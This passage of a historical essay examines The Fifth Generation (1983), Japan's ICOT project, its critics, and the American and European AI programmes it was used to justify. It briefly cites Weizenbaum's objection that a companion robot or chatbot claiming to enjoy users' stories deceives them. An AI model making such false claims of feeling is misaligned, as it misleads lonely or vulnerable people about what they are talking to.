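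The linguist J. Marshall Unger gave a different explanation in *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* (1987), tracing the project to the difficulty of using Japanese on computers. Written Japanese uses thousands of characters called kanji, and many of them sound alike. Someone who types a word by its sound may get several candidates, and choosing the right one can depend on the meaning of the sentence. A computer that understood Japanese could make that choice automatically. Unger thought no amount of computing power would overcome the handicaps of the writing system.

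The Japanese writing system was probably one motive among several. It helps to explain why the planners cared so much about ordinary language and untrained users. It does not explain the rest of the programme very well, because theorem provers do not help people type, and ICOT kept building parallel machines after it had dropped most of its language goals.

None of this changes the forecast, which was about how the project would affect the balance of power, whatever its planners wanted. If Nakamura and Shibuya are right, Feigenbaum and McCorduck deserve more blame for expecting a different result, and ICOT deserves less for the result it got.

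### The robot, the newspaper and the doctor

The book also described machines for everyday life, and these forecasts have aged better. The best known is a "geriatric robot" that bathes and feeds old people, wheels them outside and, above all, listens. It asks to hear the same stories again and "never gets tired of hearing those stories". An "intelligent newspaper" learns what its reader cares about and gathers articles to suit. To support their idea of a "mechanical doctor", Feigenbaum and McCorduck cited English studies in which many patients were more candid with a computer terminal than with a physician, who seemed to disapprove of them.

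Weizenbaum quoted all three at length in The New York Review of Books and found them horrifying. He objected that the robot would systematically lie to old people by telling them it enjoyed their stories, and that the newspaper would collect information about its readers that could just as easily go to the police. His main objection was that such machines let people avoid the real problem. If patients prefer a terminal to a doctor, he argued, somebody should find out what is wrong with the doctors or their working conditions and fix it. He thought the book welcomed a world in which people would hardly need to meet.

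Feigenbaum and McCorduck continued the argument with Weizenbaum on the magazine's letters page that December. They called the geriatric robot an "obvious sendup" and joked that they had halted all work on it. Weizenbaum replied that somebody could and would build it, and that it fitted naturally into the world the rest of the book described. His forecast that it would be built proved better than theirs. About twenty years later, researchers at Carnegie Mellon built Nursebot Pearl, whose designer had never heard of the geriatric robot. Pearl was about four feet high and reminded nursing-home residents to take their medicine.

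McCorduck changed her mind about the joke. By 2019 she was in her seventies and had watched friends struggle with poorly trained and badly paid home helpers. She expected that by 2030 half of working adults would be looking after somebody informally, and concluded that there would never be enough people to do the job. "Sign me up," she wrote. She really differs from Weizenbaum in comparing the robot with the care that most old people are likely to get, rather than with a kind and attentive person.

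By late 2026, software can do the listening. Anyone with a phone can tell a chatbot the same story every evening and get a reply that sounds interested, and Weizenbaum's complaint about lying still applies. People also describe their symptoms to chatbots and ask what might be wrong, which is most of what the mechanical doctor was meant to do. Physical care has been slower to arrive. McCorduck reported in 2019 that cost had kept care robots out of most homes, and that a European system of smart clothing, sensors and a robot cost about 10,000 euros.

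The personalized newspaper was the most accurate forecast. Feigenbaum and McCorduck expected readers to tell the system their interests, but suggested that it could also infer these from their browsing. They asked "What makes you steam?" and proposed that the system might gather more of that. Social media feeds now do almost exactly this, and Weizenbaum's worry about who else would use the information has proved equally justified.

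### How these machines came to work

The machines of 2026 do not work as *The Fifth Generation* predicted. As Tokyo Weekender points out, the Fifth Generation computers were supposed to reason over a built-in knowledge base, while today's language models generate text from patterns learned in training. A program adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts its training text well. In the process, the model absorbs much of what doctors have written down, without anyone having to interview a doctor for an hour to obtain each rule. McCorduck notes that computers now do the knowledge engineer's job automatically, using large data sets.

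Feigenbaum's knowledge principle has held up fairly well. Language models are useful partly because they contain an enormous amount of specific knowledge, as he said intelligent programs would have to. The belief that people would have to put the knowledge in by hand turned out to be wrong. The principle also does not hold everywhere. McCorduck describes DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and Go and reached championship strength by playing against itself.

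McCorduck also mentions a claim that the project's many levels of programming anticipated deep learning, the method behind these systems. The resemblance is slight, because ICOT's engineers wrote each level of their software, while the layers in a deep learning system hold numbers that the computer adjusts during training.

### Japan's place in AI

Japan does not lead in AI. Garvey wrote in 2020 that the United States and China dominated the field, and they still do. The strongest models in late 2026 are American, and the best models that anyone can download are Chinese. Ma and Chan (2025), in *Japan's long return to artificial intelligence*, describe Japan as a former pioneer of machine learning that is making a renewed push, as much for economic resilience as for technological standing.

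Japan's record is better in robotics, where McCorduck ranks its researchers among the world's leaders. But Japan had no suitable robots ready when the Fukushima nuclear plant melted down in 2011, because officials had thought such an accident impossible and had not paid for machines that could withstand the radiation. The Pentagon's research agency then held a contest for disaster robots. SCHAFT, a Japanese company that Google had bought, won the trials in December 2013, and a South Korean team won the final in 2015.

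### What the authors said later

"The Fifth Generation" harshly criticised IBM as hostile to AI. In April 1983 Ralph Gomory, the company's head of research, told McCorduck at a party that IBM had no such bias and invited her to see its laboratory. She went, and revised the passage for the paperback.

McCorduck discussed the outcome only briefly in 2019, writing that the project had in the end fallen somewhat short of Japanese hopes. That is true, and she gave the usual explanations for the project's troubles, but she didn't mention that she and Feigenbaum had made a prediction of their own.

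Feigenbaum was proud of the book when he talked to Nilsson in 2007. He recalled somebody saying that it was "okay to be wrong as long as you're not boring", and credited McCorduck with making sure they were not boring. He also described the Japanese plan more modestly than he had in 1983, saying that its purpose had been to "essentially close the gap with Americans in computation".

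## The call for an American national effort

Feigenbaum and McCorduck ended their book with five ways the United States could respond to the Japanese project. According to The Christian Science Monitor, these were to do nothing and muddle through, form industrial consortia, start a joint venture with Japan, concentrate on software alone, or set up a national laboratory for knowledge technology. They strongly favoured the laboratory. They thought American researchers were good enough, but that Americans disliked group projects and distrusted any government role in private business.

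The joint venture was a more serious option than it may seem. According to Garvey's *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018), Feigenbaum praised the project and called for more international collaboration in an invited keynote at the October 1981 Tokyo conference. He then went home and toured computer science departments at his own expense to warn of the threat. Japan also invited Britain to take part, but a British delegation at the same conference concluded that Britain would do better to copy the project than to join it.

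### How big a project

Reviewers disagreed about what Feigenbaum and McCorduck were calling for. Weizenbaum, in The New York Review of Books, thought they wanted a project on the scale of the moon landings, and Birss read the book as a call for a centrally planned drive as big as the space programme. McCarthy, in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, called them "properly cautious" about the kind of project America needed.

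In passages that Garvey quotes from the book, Feigenbaum and McCorduck called for "a large-scale concentrated project of our own" and compared it to "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". Weizenbaum and Birss were therefore right about the size of the proposed project, although the book compared it to the shuttle rather than Apollo.

McCarthy opposed a project designed like Apollo, where the planners could see all the way to the end before they started. The book does not seem to have demanded such a design. In their magazine adaptation, Feigenbaum and McCorduck urge the country to act at once but ask only that "whatever plan is chosen" should show qualities such as optimism, pragmatism and audacity. This is cautious, but too vague to have helped an official write a budget.

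### The defence argument

A Pentagon official told Feigenbaum and McCorduck that his department would pay for an American Fifth Generation project if they could think of a good defence application. Weizenbaum's review describes the case they made in a six-page chapter.

- Israel had recently shot down 79 Syrian aircraft and lost none, largely through "intelligent human electronic battle management". In future, computers would do this.
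- The United States could not let the technology slip away to Japan or anyone else, and Japan was casual about technological secrets.
- Weapons were getting more expensive, and very precise ones would allow the armed forces to use fewer.
- The Defense Department needed access to the newest technology.
- It also needed the ability to shape that technology for military use.

The argument about secrecy is partly self-defeating. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were presumably worried that a country careless with secrets might leak them to the Soviet Union, but such a country is also unlikely to keep them from the United States. ICOT eventually gave its software away. The last two arguments are better, but they show only that the United States needed strong AI research of its own. It already had that, thanks largely to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which by Weizenbaum's estimate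 had spent about $500 million on computer research.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck's case for urgency was mostly economic. Weizenbaum complained that they promised "other compelling reasons" for the project and then gave only military ones, which may be true of the forty pages he had in mind.

### What governments and companies did

The United States never built the laboratory. It did form an industrial consortium, a version of the second option, and it started a military research programme that was not among the options. Britain and the European Community also started programmes. In the table, the American figures come from Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), and the British and European sums come from Garvey.

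| Programme | Dates | Money | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) | Formed in 1982, opened September 1983 | About $300 million over eight years | Shared company research on computer-aided design, computer architecture, software and chip packaging |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | 1983 to 1993 | About $1 billion on top of DARPA's other computer research | Machine intelligence, with military applications |
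| Alvey Programme (Britain) | 1984 to 1990 | About $500 million | Chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and human-computer interaction |
| ESPRIT (European Community) | From 1984 | About $1.5 billion over five years | Joint research on information technology |

MCC was the closest thing to ICOT in form, because researchers from competing companies worked together in one organisation. Nineteen companies had joined by the time it opened in Austin, Texas, under Admiral Bobby Inman. Joining cost $150,000 at first and later $1 million, and each company then funded the research it wanted. For three years, only the companies that had paid for a piece of research could license its patents.

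Companies had reason to fear that such cooperation would break the antitrust laws, and IBM and AT&T reportedly stayed out of MCC for this reason. In 1984 Congress gave research consortia some protection and cut the damages they could face by two-thirds. Roland and Shiman count more than 173 consortia registered between then and 1991. The change in the law probably did more for joint research than MCC, which eventually closed. Feigenbaum thought MCC's AI group was excellent. One of its members, Doug Lenat, spent years there having people enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and later continued the work at his own company.

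The Strategic Computing Initiative was much more ambitious. Its plan of October 1983 included a driverless reconnaissance vehicle for the Army, a computer assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. The vehicle would cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour and report what it found. The planners estimated that it would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules that could apply 7,000 rules a second. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second, so the new one had to be about three times as large and at least 70 times as fast.

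Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme never achieved machine intelligence but did have "some remarkable technological successes". Its managers dropped what was not working and continued with the rest under the name high-performance computing. Well before the programme ended, Jacob Schwartz made deep cuts to AI research at DARPA's main computing office, which he ran from 1987 to 1989. Schwartz was the New York University computer scientist who had expected AI to take a couple of centuries.

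There is less evidence for judging Alvey and ESPRIT. Treleaven, who advised the European Commission, told ICOT's evaluators in 1992 that the Japanese project had changed how Europe organised its research. But he also thought that Japan's software industry had overtaken Europe's during the 1980s, when both programmes were running. He was praising ICOT at the time, so he may have exaggerated. If he was even roughly right, the European programmes did not achieve what governments mainly wanted from them.

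Garvey complains that Americans called the Japanese project a failure without holding the Western projects to the same standard. Roland and Shiman are an exception. In their history, which DARPA commissioned and then stopped supporting, they reported that the agency's programme had missed its main goal.

### How much the book had to do with it

Feigenbaum told Nilsson that the book had "a huge influence" on getting Strategic Computing started, because it "got congressional staffs behind that". Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico came with his staff to ask him whether the United States was falling behind. But Feigenbaum said he could not take credit for all the activity that led to MCC.

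The dates do not support the idea that the book started either programme.

- **Autumn 1981:** Japan announces its project. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, suggests a large new programme to the agency's director, Robert Cooper.
- **Early 1982:** William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, calls 18 industry leaders to a meeting in Florida. They form MCC.
- **September 1982:** Kahn writes the first plan for what became Strategic Computing. It asks for $648 million to $730 million over six years and gives competition with Japan as the reason.
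- **April 1983:** DARPA announces the programme to Congress.
- **July 1983:** Compute! (1983), a magazine for home computer users, describes *The Fifth Generation* as recently published.
- **October 1983:** DARPA finishes the full plan.

Cooper had also tried the idea on influential members of Congress after Kahn's first plan, and they had liked it. In Roland and Shiman's account, he saw the Japanese project as a "potent political lever" for getting money, though he did not think it was a major threat. A popular book about the Japanese threat would have helped him in the summer and autumn of 1983, when DARPA was still shaping the programme and seeking money for it. Feigenbaum's smaller claim, that the book "definitely helped sell that project", is easy to believe. The evidence for a "huge" influence is mainly his own word.

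Feigenbaum's lectures may have mattered more than the book, since they began earlier. He gave so many that his doctor told him to travel less. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, also raised the alarm. He said that when he heard of the Japanese plan he "got on the horn and started screaming". He wrote to the heads of computer companies, and Norris called the Florida meeting partly in response. The companies formed MCC the year before the book came out, although it did not open until afterward. Garvey nevertheless describes MCC as an answer to the book that came within months of its publication.

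The book had even less influence on the British and European programmes. John Alvey's committee, which designed the British one, reported in 1982, the year before the book came out, and Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that Britain and France were already preparing their own plans. Garvey's claim that the size of the Strategic Computing budget inspired ESPRIT seems doubtful, because the article he cites for ESPRIT's budget appeared in November 1983, only days after DARPA finished its plan.

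Feigenbaum told Nilsson that a history of Strategic Computing, evidently Roland and Shiman's, was the work of "a historian with an agenda" who wanted to show Kahn looking after his friends. The book does contain evidence of close ties between DARPA and the researchers it paid. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University boasted that "the guys who ran IPTO [Kahn's office] were ourselves". Feigenbaum was not a neutral judge of this, because his laboratory had depended on DARPA for years.

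### Whether anyone could plan the discoveries

McCarthy agreed that AI needed money but thought a national plan was a bad way to spend it. Apollo worked because it needed no new scientific discoveries, so its managers could cut whatever was not in the plan. In AI nobody knew which research would matter, so cutting everything outside the plan would be disastrous. He wanted researchers to propose their own goals and funders to choose among the proposals. He feared that under a single government plan, the group with the best political skills would get its ideas adopted. He pointed out that the integrated circuits of 1983 descended from an approach that had been refused government support in 1960. He welcomed MCC because it gave basic research a source of money other than the federal government.

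Kahn and Cooper had much the same argument inside DARPA. Kahn wanted to fund chips, computer architecture and AI, and let the applications follow. Cooper needed to show Congress applications with dates. Kahn said this was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they were going to find. Cooper mostly got his way, and the final plan had timelines running to 1993, although a July 1983 draft had said that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", which can't be scheduled.

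The results favour McCarthy. Strategic Computing improved computer hardware but did not produce machine intelligence, and ICOT's record was similar. The best evidence for his view may be the history of "the new connectionism", which Roland and Shiman mention only in passing. This approach modelled computers on the network of neurons in the brain. The programme encountered it in the late 1980s, but interest in it faded before the programme ended. Today's AI systems are descended from that line of work, which survived while interest was low because a few researchers kept following their own ideas.

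Feigenbaum and McCorduck could fairly reply that they had never asked for a rigid plan, and that a national laboratory could have paid for open-ended research. They could also say that more money for neural networks in 1988 would not have produced a modern chatbot, because computers were far too slow. McCarthy's method did not guarantee success either. He chose his own direction and tried for decades to give computers common sense, but had not succeeded. Still, he was right that a plan could not schedule such discoveries, which was all he had argued.

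### The military purpose

Weizenbaum objected on moral grounds. He thought students should know, before they entered an AI laboratory, what their work would be used for. Most of the companies that would recruit them, he wrote, were busy finding "still faster, more reliable ways to kill ever more people". In his view, the book's praise for DARPA helped to hide this.

He was right about the purpose of the American programme. DARPA announced it to Congress three weeks after President Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, later known as "Star Wars". Cooper linked the two programmes in testimony more than once, and in 1984 work on a new material for chips moved from one to the other.

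A defender of the programme could point to its planned spending. In Kahn's draft of May 1983, military applications got $130.5 million of the $689 million for the first phase, less than a fifth, and most of the rest was for general computing research. DARPA had also paid for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which makes the book's talk of "major benefits for the whole human race" less absurd than Weizenbaum thought.

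Strategic Computing produced less frightening results than Weizenbaum had expected. The land vehicle project helped lay the groundwork for driverless cars, and a planning program called DART helped the US military move troops and supplies in the Gulf War of 1991. But the results were less frightening partly because the more ambitious machines did not work, so the people who wanted those machines deserve little credit. Weizenbaum's advice to students was still sound, because they could not have known in 1983 that the pilot's assistant would fall short.

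### The comparison with China

Garvey's main lesson from the 1980s is that warning of a threat can raise research money as well as promising results can. AI researchers had lost credibility in the 1970s by promising too much. Feigenbaum could no longer win support that way, so in Garvey's account he warned that Japan would develop the technology first. Promises and warnings are both claims about the future, and the money arrives before anyone can check them. Garvey quotes someone at a Strategic Computing conference who considered the programme "already a success" because "we've got the money".

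In 2018 Garvey saw the same thing starting to happen between the United States and China, but thought the Chinese threat "may have some substance behind it". China's government had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to combine civilian and military research. In 2020 Garvey studied the 1980s race for lessons about the American contest with China.

The comparison between Japan and China holds up politically, because in both cases a foreign government published an ambitious plan and people who wanted more money for AI at home used it to make their case. But the two countries are very different rivals. Japan was an American ally that relied on the United States for its defence, and its project was civilian. China is a military competitor and has said openly that it wants to lead.

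The evidence is also much better now. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had to judge a plan and a room of forty people. Today anyone can download the leading Chinese models and test them against American ones, so claims that China is ahead or behind need not rest on its government's announcements.

Donahue argues that the project puzzled American researchers who visited Japan in the 1980s because they looked for the goals of American AI research and did not find them. The Japanese planners meant something different by "AI" and were more concerned with how it would fit into society and the economy. Americans who judge China only by how close it is to building the most powerful model could make the same mistake.
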